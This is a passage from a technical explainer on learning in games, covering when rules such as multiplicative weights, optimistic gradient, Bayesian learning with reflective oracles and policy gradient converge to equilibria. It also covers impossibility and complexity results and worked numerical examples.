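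Softmax choice has a similar effect on other learning rules. *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies very large populations whose members track their regret for each action and choose by softmax. In its continuous-time model, agents who start with different policies become more alike over time. The populations converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium in a class of zero-sum games, and to a connected set of such equilibria in a class of potential games. In a potential game, one function rises whenever a player raises their own payoff by changing action. The drivers who learn too fast are also playing a potential game, so the convergence result depends on learning in small steps.

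### What the calm costs

A quantal response equilibrium generally isn't a Nash equilibrium of the original game. At the resting point of the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1, each agent earns about 1.63 a round. It could earn 1.91 by always defecting, but its softmax rule keeps it exploring. Both agents earn more than the 1 they would get at the Nash equilibrium, but only because they sometimes cooperate while exploring. With T = 10, they cooperate 46% of the time, which is close to choosing at random.

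The xy game shows the same drawback when its equilibrium isn't at zero. If the payoff is (x − 1)(y − 1), the equilibrium is x = y = 1, but players who shrink their numbers by 1% a step settle at about x = 0.89 and y = 1.09. A weaker pull toward zero would bring them closer to the equilibrium. But with steps of 0.1, any pull below about 0.5% is too weak to stop the spiral, so the players would also have to take smaller steps, and more of them, to settle.

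## Is there a learning rule that always reaches equilibrium?

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, but his proof gives players no reliable way to reach one. Each of the learning rules described so far fails in some game. Multiplicative weights can fail even when play is averaged over time. Daskalakis, Frongillo and colleagues proved in *On Learning Algorithms for Nash Equilibria* that, in a three-action game of Shapley's, the rule drives the players' action frequencies away from the only equilibrium from almost any starting point. Since 2003, researchers have proved that families of rules must fail in some games. Other work shows that Bayesian players can get close to an equilibrium, under strong assumptions about their beliefs and computing power.

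### Learning without knowing what the others want

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no uncoupled learning rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on its own payoff function and everyone's current policies, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Multiplicative weights and fictitious play are both uncoupled. The theorem doesn't assume that players try to raise their payoffs. It covers rules that run in continuous time, respond smoothly to the current policies and make small deviations from equilibrium die out exponentially.

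One of their two proofs uses a game in which three players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets a payoff of 1 for differing from player 2, player 2 for differing from player 3, and player 3 for differing from player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three show heads half the time. If player 1 shows heads 51% of the time and the others 50%, a convergent rule would presumably move player 1 back towards 50%.

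Changing one payoff gives a new game, in which player 3 earns 1.04 instead of 1 for showing heads when player 1 shows tails. The equilibrium of this game is 51%, 50% and 50%, so a convergent rule must keep all three players there. Player 1's own payoffs and the current policies are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must update player 1's policy the same way in both. Player 1 therefore stays at 51% in the original game too.

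The same argument applies to the other two players, so no player's own deviation pulls that player back. Near the equilibrium, the sum of these three pulls determines how fast a small cloud of starting points loses volume. Since all three are zero, the cloud doesn't shrink as fast as convergence would require.

Uncoupled rules do converge in some special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum and two-player potential games. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that in these families a player's own payoffs give some information about the other player's payoffs, and fully determine them in zero-sum games.

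Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* showed that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) with probability one, if the game has one. For example, if nobody changed action between the last two rounds and a player's own action was a best reply, that player could repeat it, and otherwise pick at random. Once the players hit a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they stay there. But searching at random can be slow. With ten players, two actions each and one pure equilibrium, they have to hit the right one of 1,024 combinations twice in a row, which takes roughly a million rounds.

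### A game whose equilibria form a loop

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a rule could always reach equilibrium if it used everyone's payoffs. The theorem places no limit on the information or computing power a rule may use. It requires only that the rule be deterministic and continuous, that the next policies depend on the current ones alone, and that players at an equilibrium stay there.

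Under their strict definition, a rule converges only if there is a continuous quantity V, called a Lyapunov function, that falls whenever the players are not at an equilibrium and has the same value at any two equilibria joined by an unbroken path of equilibria. They prove that no rule, whether it runs in continuous time or in rounds, meets this definition in the following game. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

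| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Top and Left form an equilibrium. From there, the players can take turns shifting gradually from one strategy to another, and every mixture along the way is also an equilibrium. The column player shifts from Left to Right, the row player from Top to Middle, the column player from Right to Centre, the row player from Middle to Bottom, the column player from Centre to Left, and the row player from Bottom back to Top. These six shifts form a closed loop of equilibria, and the game has no others.

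The proof compares the shape of this loop with the shape of the space of all policies, which is a solid body without holes. If V existed, the rule would carry every pair of policies into a thin tube around the loop while the loop stayed still. The tube has a hole through the middle, and no continuous motion that leaves the loop still can turn a solid body without holes into such a tube. In two dimensions, it would be like shrinking a disc onto its rim without tearing it.

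Gil Kalai and Venkat Anantharam separately raised an apparent counterexample. Let every point (x, y) in a disc of radius 1 move straight up at speed 1 − x² − y². The speed is zero on the rim and positive inside, so each interior point rises towards the rim. If a point starts just above the bottom, V starts close to its value on the rim and ends at that value. But V would also have to fall by a fixed amount as the point crossed the middle, so no suitable V exists. Players following such a rule would always approach an equilibrium, but a tiny nudge off the bottom of the rim would send them across to the top.

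So the theorem excludes only the stricter kind of convergence, which makes it narrower than the informal summary, where Milionis and colleagues say that players fail to converge from certain starting points. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that every game, including this one, has a learning rule under which play from every starting point approaches some equilibrium.

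The impossibility result also extends to approximate equilibria. At an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing alone. For small ε, the ε-equilibria of the game above form a thicker loop that still has a hole, and small changes to the game's 18 payoffs don't close it. The games for which convergence fails therefore have positive measure, so drawing all 18 payoffs at random from a wide enough range has some chance of producing one. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) reports numerical evidence that the result holds for every ε up to 0.09. However, this version assumes that players stop at every ε-equilibrium, even if they could still gain a little by moving.

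Neither version covers random rules. Players who keep switching to random policies will eventually get as close to an equilibrium as one likes, though it may take exponentially long. For players with memory, Milionis and colleagues can prove the result only under further assumptions.

### When equilibrium exists but is hard to find

The loop depends on exact ties between payoffs. For instance, if the row player chooses Middle, the column player gets 0 from all three actions. A two-player game is degenerate if some policy that uses k actions gives the other player more than k best replies. This game is degenerate because Middle is a single action with three best replies. Tiny random changes to the payoffs break such ties, so almost all games are nondegenerate, and their equilibria are isolated points.

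For every nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that converges even in their strict sense. The rule moves all the players straight towards one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to the sum of what each could gain by changing strategy alone. The distance to that equilibrium serves as V. The drawback is that someone has to find an equilibrium before the players can start learning.

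Finding a Nash equilibrium may be infeasible for large games. A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, and P is the class of such problems. Problems in another class, PPAD, always have a solution, but nobody knows a tractable method that solves all of them. In a typical PPAD problem, a short program describes an enormous network of one-way paths that never branch or merge. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of any path. That path must end somewhere, but following it could take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game is as hard as any problem in PPAD, so a tractable method for it would show that P = PPAD, which most researchers consider unlikely.

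This doesn't immediately rule out a useful learning rule. A rule could take exponentially many steps to converge while each step was easy to compute, and that would be enough for what Biggar and colleagues call local tractability. Multiplicative weights is locally tractable but doesn't always converge. The known rules that always converge have the opposite problem. Biggar and colleagues worked out what would follow if various convergent rules were locally tractable:

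| Rule | Consequence if each step were tractable | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Head straight for one chosen equilibrium | P = PPAD | Proved |
| Divide the policies into regions, each with its own equilibrium to approach | NP = RP | Proved |
| Any rule with a Lyapunov function that is also tractable | PPAD = CLS | Proved |
| Any rule that converges in every game | P = PPAD | Conjectured |

NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that is easy to check, and RP contains those that a fast randomised method can solve. CLS contains the PPAD problems that repeated small improvements can also solve. Most researchers doubt that NP equals RP or that CLS equals PPAD.

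The first result has a short proof. From any point, the chosen equilibrium must lie on the line in the direction the rule would move, and Biggar and colleagues give a tractable method for finding every equilibrium on a given line. So if the rule's steps were easy to compute, one step would be enough to solve the game. The proof for the rule with regions also involves checking a line for equilibria, but the line starts from a random point. If it contains an equilibrium, the game almost certainly has only one, and deciding whether a game has only one equilibrium is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

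The general conjecture may be difficult to prove. The usual approach would be to show that someone could work out an equilibrium by querying a convergent rule at a modest number of points. Biggar and colleagues imagine an adversary who answers each query with a tiny step of the rule from Nash's 1950 proof, which anyone can compute but which can cycle forever. Afterwards, the adversary describes a convergent rule that agrees with all those answers and moves straight toward an equilibrium almost everywhere else. The person asking therefore learns nothing they couldn't have computed alone. Unless P = PPAD, this approach can't prove the conjecture, and Biggar and colleagues know of no other that has worked for results of this kind.

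### Can anyone predict where play will go?

Learning doesn't always reach equilibrium, and where it goes can be impossible to calculate. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, proved this for the replicator equation, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. They constructed a game in which learning can carry out any computation. The starting policy encodes a program and its input, and play enters a particular region of policies if and only if the program halts with a particular output. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will halt, so no algorithm can decide, for every starting policy and every region, whether play will ever enter that region.

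The construction combines two earlier results. Robert Cardona and others had found a flow on a 17-dimensional sphere, given by polynomials of degree 58, that simulates a universal computer. Andrade and others had shown that the replicator equation can reproduce any polynomial flow exactly if the game has more actions than the flow's equations have distinct terms. A polynomial of degree 58 in 18 variables can have about 10^17 terms, so the game may be far larger than any that people or programs play.

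This limit on prediction differs from chaos, where forecasts fail because nobody can measure the starting policies precisely enough. In Andrade and colleagues' game, a forecaster who knows the payoffs and the starting policy exactly can simulate play for as long as they like. But if play hasn't entered the region yet, they may have no way of knowing whether it ever will.

Andrade and colleagues conclude that it is also undecidable whether learning gets close to an equilibrium. This conclusion goes beyond their main theorem, whose regions represent the outputs of programs and need not contain equilibria. They prove that multiplicative weights, run in rounds, can simulate computers with bounded memory, but the unbounded case is open. Learning can still be predicted in particular games, such as matching pennies, where a conserved quantity gives the whole path.

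Biggar and colleagues are more hopeful about coarser predictions. They conjecture that one tractable algorithm can describe all the attractors of the replicator equation (the sets of policies that nearby play approaches) in any game, and that another can tell which attractor play will reach from a given start. An attractor may contain many smaller regions, so knowing that play approaches it wouldn't tell us whether play enters a particular region. Biggar and colleagues propose that game theorists treat attractors, instead of Nash equilibria, as the outcome of a game.

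### Players who learn to predict each other

In the Bayesian approach, each player starts with a prior over the policies the others might be using, updates it as the game is repeated, and plays the best reply to its current beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that, for any ε above zero, such players eventually play an ε-equilibrium of the repeated game if each gives positive prior probability to the policies the others are actually using. Researchers call this condition a grain of truth.

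A player can learn to predict an opponent even if its prior gives the opponent's true policy only a small probability. Suppose an opponent always shows heads, and a player gives that policy a prior probability of 1% and fair coin-flipping 99%. Each heads doubles the odds in favour of the true policy, so after 14 rounds its probability is above 99%. If the prior probability had been zero, it would have stayed at zero. Once every player predicts the others accurately and replies optimally, none can gain much by changing its policy.

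The difficulty is that the other players are also Bayesian, so their policies are best replies to their own beliefs. The set of policies that players consider possible must therefore include the best replies to beliefs about that same set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each policy in the set cooperates until some fixed round, or forever, but switches to permanent defection as soon as the partner defects. If a patient player expects its partner to start defecting in round 50, its best reply is to start in round 49, and that policy is also in the set. Two such players either cooperate forever or both defect from some round onwards. But if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, it no longer contains every best reply.

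Larger sets usually have this problem because predicting a policy takes more computing than following it. Suppose each player considers every program that chooses its move within 1,000 steps. To weigh them all, the player must run many such programs, which takes far more than 1,000 steps, so the player's own policy is outside the set that its opponent considers. Raising the limit to a million steps also increases the computing needed for prediction. John Nachbar, in 1997 and 2005, and Dean Foster and Peyton Young, in 2001, proved that no set with a grain of truth can have certain desirable properties all at once.

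### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Leike and colleagues solved the problem by giving all players access to a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that takes a program, an input and a number p, and reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle, so a player can query the oracle about an opponent who is querying it about that player.

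This seems to allow a paradox, because a program could query the oracle about whether it is itself more likely to output 1 than 0, and then output the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering at random with even odds. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the definition allows either answer in a tie. Matching pennies has the same resolution, since a player has to randomise when the opponent would exploit any predictable choice.

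With the oracle, predicting a policy no longer requires more computational power than following it. Leike and colleagues construct a set that contains every computable policy and also the Bayesian best replies to a wide range of priors over that same set. So each player can have a grain of truth about the others, even though they all reason about each other.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach its answers. At stage k, the program assigns answers to the first k questions, with probabilities in steps of 1/2^k, and checks them for consistency by running the program each question is about for k steps. It backtracks when it finds a contradiction. The guesses for any question eventually become accurate, but nobody can tell at a given stage whether they have.

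A grain of truth isn't enough to guarantee equilibrium if the players also have to learn the rules of the game. Even a Bayesian player that predicts the others perfectly may avoid a good action forever because it expects a trap, just as a lone Bayesian learner can. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players instead use Thompson sampling, which explores enough to avoid this problem, they converge to an ε-equilibrium in any unknown computable environment.

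The 2016 construction covered only oracles for programs that output 0 or 1. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a limit-computable reflective oracle for any finite set of outputs, so a program can choose directly among several actions.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), agents have beliefs about whole universes that contain both themselves and their environment, so they predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can use its own behaviour as evidence about similar agents. Suppose two of them play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the two Q-learners in the previous section. If one believes that the other's choice will match its own with probability 0.9, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting. It would cooperate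 even in a single round, where mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium. The paper therefore defines new kinds of equilibrium for embedded agents, and it gives its own solution to the grain-of-truth problem.

### Why both lines can be right

Kalai and Lehrer's players succeed without needing to know each other's payoffs. This doesn't contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, which covers rules in which the next move depends only on the current policies. A Bayesian's beliefs depend on the whole history of play, so the same current policies can lead to different next moves. The grain of truth also supplies information that an uncoupled rule doesn't have, because players who don't know what the others want must already have included the others' actual policies among the possibilities.

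The two lines of work also define success differently. Hart and Mas-Colell require play to reach the equilibrium of a game played once, while the Bayesian players approach an equilibrium of the whole repeated game. Two players who cooperate forever in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each because the other would punish a defection, meet the Bayesian standard but not Hart and Mas-Colell's. The Bayesian results also don't depend on a single quantity that falls from every starting point, which the loop of equilibria makes impossible.

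Reflective oracles don't contradict the conjecture about PPAD either, because it concerns rules whose every step is tractable, and no program can compute a reflective oracle. A real agent could only use the guesses available when it has to act, and the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that those guesses are accurate by then.

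## Which single-learner guarantees survive when others learn too?

A learner on its own can have several guarantees: low regret, a policy that settles, gradient steps that lead to the best policy, or Q-values that become correct. Each proof makes different assumptions about the environment, so other learners undermine some guarantees more than others. Regret bounds assume almost nothing and still hold in every one-state game, whereas the Q-learning theorem assumes an MDP, so it holds only if the other players have stopped learning or are barely changing their policies.

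### Regret bounds

Suppose a player uses multiplicative weights with d actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, and sees after each round what every action would have earned. If the step size suits the number of rounds T, the player's regret is at most √(T ln d / 2). With three actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 74, or 0.0074 a round. The bound holds for every sequence of payoffs, even one that an adversary picks to do as much harm as possible, so it still holds when the opponents are learning.

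The regret bound can even improve when opponents learn gradually, because they are easier to predict than an adversary. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that keep each player's total regret below a constant in zero-sum games if everyone uses them. In other finite games, comparable methods limit regret to a power of log T.

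Some single-learner methods have no such bound. In matching pennies, a Q-learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate is as predictable as the agent that alternated heads and tails, so an opponent who knows its estimates can also make its regret at least one point per round.

The bounds also concern problems with a single state. In a game with several states, the other players' policies affect both the reward for each action and the state that follows. Mandal notes that low regret is computationally hard to achieve when transition probabilities keep changing. Achieving it also requires too much data if the learner sees only the results of its own actions.

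### What low regret implies about average play

Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions, one for each player, from a distribution that everyone knows. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player could gain by committing to one fixed action before the draw while the others follow the mediator.

No-regret play leads to such equilibria, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let μ give the share of the T rounds in which the players chose each combination of actions. A player's average payoff over those rounds equals its expected payoff when the mediator draws from μ. The average payoff that a fixed action would have earned against the others' actual moves equals the expected payoff from committing to that action. Therefore

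largest gain from committing to a fixed action = regret / T

If every player's average regret goes to zero or below, no player can gain much by committing to one fixed action, and μ approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. It may keep moving within that set.

Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices can be correlated under μ. In the version of Shapley's game described earlier, the first player scores if the numbers match, and the second scores if its number is one higher. Suppose the players spend equal time on each of the six combinations in the cycle: 1 and 1, 1 and 2, 2 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 3, 3 and 1. Each player scores half the time, but a player who always chose the same number would score only a third of the time. So the cycle is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

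In a two-player zero-sum game, the averages do approach a Nash equilibrium. Let player 1 receive u(x, y) and player 2 lose the same amount, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the policies they have used. A fixed policy x would have earned u(x, ȳ) a round against player 2's past policies, so

regret₁ / T = max u(x, ȳ) − average payoff

regret₂ / T = average payoff − min u(x̄, y)

where the maximum runs over player 1's policies x and the minimum over player 2's policies y. When we add the two lines, the average payoff cancels. What remains is the duality gap of x̄ and ȳ, the sum of what the two players could gain by changing alone, which is twice the exploitability. If each player has a regret of 74 after 10,000 rounds, the gap is about 0.015. Cai and colleagues prove the same for networks of players whose payoffs always add up to zero. Without that condition, the payoffs don't cancel and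 the argument fails.

### What low regret leaves out

A coarse correlated equilibrium can be a poor outcome. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, point out that it can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, which do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road every day. Each earns 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 otherwise, plus 0.1 for using their own headlights. Driving without lights is therefore strictly dominated. But if the drivers never use their lights and alternate between both keeping left and both keeping right, each earns 1 a day. The best fixed action, such as always keeping left with lights on, would have earned only 0.6 on average. Both drivers therefore have a regret of −0.4 a day, even though they take only dominated actions.

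Multiplicative weights wouldn't end up there, because each round it multiplies the odds of driving left without lights rather than with them by e^(−0.1η). But low regret alone doesn't rule out that outcome.

Regret is also calculated as if the others' moves did not depend on the learner's. Suppose a learner defects for 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, with the payoffs used earlier. It earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Defecting was the best fixed action against the moves tit-for-tat actually made, so the learner's regret is zero. But if the learner had always cooperated, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the learner would have earned 300.

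Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed policy regret in 2012 to count this loss. Policy regret compares the learner's total with what a fixed action would have earned if the opponent had reacted to it. Here it is 300 − 104 = 196. They proved that no bandit learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent with unlimited memory. Such an opponent could base all its later behavior on the learner's first move, and the learner cannot know in advance which move to make.

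If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, the learner can repeat each action long enough to see how the opponent reacts. Suppose it treats blocks of ten rounds as single rounds. Against tit-for-tat, a block of cooperation earns at least 2.7 a round, because only its first round can bring a payoff of 0. A block of defection earns at most 1.4 a round. An ordinary bandit method will therefore learn to cooperate. Arora and colleagues showed that using blocks this way turns a method whose regret grows as √T into one whose policy regret grows as T^(2/3). The learner is held to a better benchmark but learns more slowly.

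### Restoring the last iterate

In the game where one player receives xy and the other loses it, plain gradient steps of 0.1 move the players about 0.5% farther from the equilibrium each time, because each player responds to the other's current position, which is about to change. If each could respond to the other's next position instead, they would spiral inward, getting about 0.5% closer to the equilibrium with each step.

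Nobody can observe the next position, but a player can guess that the opponent will repeat its last change. If y moved from y₋ to y, the guess for its next position is y + (y − y₋) = 2y − y₋. The optimistic gradient method uses this guess:

x ← x + 0.1(2y − y₋)  y ← y − 0.1(2x − x₋)

To find the effect, combine the players' numbers into one complex number z = x + iy. The two updates then become

z ← z − 0.1i(2z − z₋)

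If each step multiplies z by λ, λ must satisfy λ² = λ − 0.1i(2λ − 1). The solutions are 0.990 − 0.1i and 0.010 − 0.1i. The second has size 0.1, so its contribution vanishes almost at once. The first has size 0.995, which means the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 0.5% a step and halves about every 137 steps. In this game the method converges for any step size below about 0.58.

The other common remedy is regularisation, such as the pull towards even odds described earlier, which stops the spiral but moves the resting point. Cai and colleagues explain that a designer who knows T in advance can choose the strength of the pull so that the gap at round T is about (log T)/T. This guarantee does not cover earlier rounds, and a guarantee for a single round is easy to achieve, since players could use any no-regret rule until round T − 1 and then switch to their average policies. If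 the pull weakens over time, the guarantee covers every round, but the gap shrinks only as 1/T^(1/4).

### Old rewards can slow convergence

Multiplicative weights also has an optimistic version, which counts the latest payoffs twice. It converges too, but Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, prove that it can take arbitrarily long, even with two actions each. In their example, the row player's losses, which are the column player's gains, are

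| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

With δ = 0.01, the row player chooses Top 99% of the time at equilibrium. Early in learning, the column player moves to Right, so Top does better than Bottom by about half a point a round and the row player settles on it. Left then does better for the column player, but only by δ a round, so the column player takes about 1/δ rounds to return to Left. By then Top has built up a large lead. When Bottom finally becomes the better reply, the row player's policy doesn't change until Bottom has made up that lead, and the column player moves too far toward Left in the meantime. After 1/δ rounds (10,000 when δ = 0.0001), the duality gap is still as large as some constant that doesn't depend on δ.

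The optimistic gradient method avoids this because it adjusts the probabilities directly. Once the probability of Top reaches 1, further losses from Bottom have no effect, so they don't accumulate and have to be offset later. The method's gap shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √T, where the constant depends only on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs.

A method that Cai and colleagues proposed in 2025 also turns good averages into a good last iterate. Each player runs optimistic multiplicative weights internally but plays the average of the policies the algorithm has produced so far. The internal update requires the player to calculate how its actions would have done against the opponent's latest internal policy, which it can do from two successive averages. If the opponent's average number in the xy game is 0.5 after nine rounds and 0.4 after ten, its tenth number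 must have been 10 × 0.4 − 9 × 0.5 = −0.5.

With d actions, the gap in round T is then at most proportional to (log d)/T. Over 10,000 rounds, the 1/T terms add up to only about 9.8, so a player loses little in total, even compared with playing the best reply in every round. But the method relies on averaging policies, and Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Harder Path* that it isn't clear how to average policies represented by neural networks.

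### Learning from payoffs alone

All these rates assume that players know what each action would have earned against the opponent's exact policy. Players who see only their own payoffs learn more slowly, and Fiegel and colleagues prove that this is partly because their play is required to converge.

In their example, the row player wants to lose as rarely as possible. The table gives its chance of a loss, and ε is a small number that may be positive or negative:

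| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Bottom | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The row player's best policy depends on the sign of ε. If the column player chooses Left with probability ½ + s, Top loses with probability ½ + s/3 − 2sε and Bottom with probability ½ − s/3. The row player can learn about ε only through the term 2sε. At equilibrium s is zero, so both rows lose half the time and the row player learns nothing about ε.

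To tell the two signs apart, the row player needs the sum of (sε)² over all rounds to reach roughly 1. If s stayed large, the row player could detect any ε above about 1/√T in T rounds. But if the column player's policy converges so that s is about 1/t^(1/4) in round t, the sum of s² over T rounds is only about 2√T. The smallest ε that the row player can detect is then about 1/T^(1/4), so its own policy can't converge faster than that either.

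Neither algorithm in that paper fully achieved this rate. One requires the players to share a random number, and the other's guarantee holds only near a round chosen in advance. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removed both restrictions. Its players add a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero, and they weaken this penalty over time.

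Players who also observe each other's actions can do better, because they can estimate every entry of the payoff table. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions*, Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) achieve a gap that shrinks as 1/√t. Their players hold their policies fixed for periods that double in length. After each period, they use a similar penalty to solve the game they have estimated so far.

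The following table leaves out constants, logarithms and the number of actions:

| What a player sees | Last-iterate gap in round t | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| What every action would have earned on average | 1/t | 100 |
| Its own payoff and both players' actions | 1/t^(1/2) | 10,000 |
| Only its own payoff, gap guaranteed on average | 1/t^(1/3) | 1 million |
| Only its own payoff, gap guaranteed with high probability | 1/t^(1/4) | 100 million |

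The constants can matter more than the rates. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves the second row's result so that the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to d, the number of actions, instead of d⁴. No algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. But with the paper's parameters, ten actions and a 90% confidence level, the algorithm's first phase lasts at least 41 million rounds, after which the guaranteed gap is 1 on a scale from 0 to 2.

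### Why random actions keep players moving

Most no-regret learners use less information than this. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, study players who see each other's actions but not the probabilities behind them. They consider two-action games whose only equilibrium requires both players to randomise, and make three assumptions about each player's rule:

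- Its regret grows no faster than √t against any opponent, which is the best possible rate.
- It depends only on the round number and the average of the opponent's past actions.
- In any given round, its probability of an action only rises or only falls as that average increases.

They prove that the policies of two such players can't converge to the equilibrium with probability one.

The randomness of the opponent's actions is enough to cause this. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies already shows heads with probability one half, and the matcher uses multiplicative weights with η = 1/√t. After 10,000 rounds, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so always showing heads would have earned the matcher about 200 more or 200 less than always showing tails. With η = 0.01, that difference shifts the matcher's log-odds of showing heads by 2, which typically puts its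 probability of heads near 88% or 12%. After a million rounds, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 1,000 and η is 0.001, so the shift is just as large.

A smaller η would reduce the swings, and η = 1/t^(3/4) would make them fade away. But the matcher would then respond more slowly to an opponent who favoured heads, and its worst-case regret would grow as t^(3/4). Optimism, which counts the last round twice, doesn't help because it changes the log odds by only 0.02 after 10,000 rounds.

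Hait and colleagues' algorithm converges with the same observations because it breaks the second assumption. Its players use the payoffs of every pair of actions, not just the opponent's average. Both players see the same data, so each can also calculate the other's policy. This makes the process closer to one shared computation than to independent learning. The convergence guarantee applies only if both players use the algorithm.

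### Policy gradient in potential games

An agent alone in a finite MDP can reach the optimal policy by exact softmax policy gradient. The closest result for several learners is for Markov potential games, which extend potential games to several states. In these games, when one player alone changes policy, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's return.

Each player's gradient therefore equals the potential's gradient with respect to that player's policy. When all players take independent gradient steps, their combined update is a gradient step on the potential. Small enough steps always raise the potential, which can't rise forever because returns are bounded. Stefanos Leonardos and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to prove that independent policy gradient reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium.

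*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) summarises how quickly this happens. With exact gradients, the number of steps needed to get within ε of an equilibrium grows as 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many steps. When players estimate gradients from samples, the first bound grew as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplied it by 64. Later work reduced the bound to 1/ε^4.5, which lowers that factor to about 23.

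The guarantee is weaker than the one for a single learner because it ensures only that the players reach an equilibrium, which may not be the best outcome. In the earlier game, two players each earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise, so a is the better choice only if the other player picks it more than a third of the time. Two learners who both start by picking a 20% of the time therefore learn to choose b, and each earns 1 instead of 2. The learning steps must also be small, or play can become chaotic, as it did for the drivers who learned too fast.

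### Strict equilibria attract learners

Both "always a" and "always b" are strict equilibria of that game, meaning that each player has exactly one best reply. Under many learning rules, play near a strict equilibrium moves towards it. If the other player chooses b 95% of the time, b earns 0.95 and a earns 0.1. A small change in the other player's policy can't reverse this advantage, so b's lead grows every round.

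Angeliki Giannou and colleagues proved a version of this in 2022 for games with several states, including games with no potential function. If players start close enough to a strict equilibrium and take suitable steps, policy gradient converges to it with high probability, even when the gradients are estimated from samples.

Flokas and colleagues prove a converse for games with one state. Under follow the regularized leader in continuous time, only strict equilibria can be both stable and attracting. They assume that players give every best reply at the equilibrium positive probability, which is true in almost all games. The volume argument from zero-sum games works here too, so a set of starting points can't shrink onto an equilibrium where players randomise. This means that the third equilibrium in the example above, where both players choose action a one third of the time, can't attract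 play from all nearby starts.

A player's own adjustments can also make an equilibrium repel play when the payoffs are smooth. Suppose the first player earns −½x² + 2xy and the second earns −½y² + 2xy. At x = y = 0, neither can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But with gradient steps of 0.1, the players update

x ← x + 0.1(2y − x)  y ← y + 0.1(2x − y)

If both numbers start at 0.01, each grows by 10% a step. The potential in this game, −½x² − ½y² + 2xy, rises without limit along the line x = y, so the argument that relies on a bounded potential doesn't apply.

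In 2020, Eric Mazumdar and colleagues found similar failures in linear-quadratic games, where the state changes linearly with the current state and the players' actions, and each player's cost is quadratic. Policy gradient can solve such a control problem for a single learner, but they constructed games with several players in which it fails to converge to the Nash equilibrium from almost every starting point, even a nearby one.

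### Q-learning against slow opponents

The Q-learning theorem still holds if the other players stop learning. Their policies then become part of an MDP, and the theorem allows any starting estimates, so the Q-learner's values converge to those of the best reply. If an opponent reacts to earlier moves, as tit-for-tat does, the state has to include those moves.

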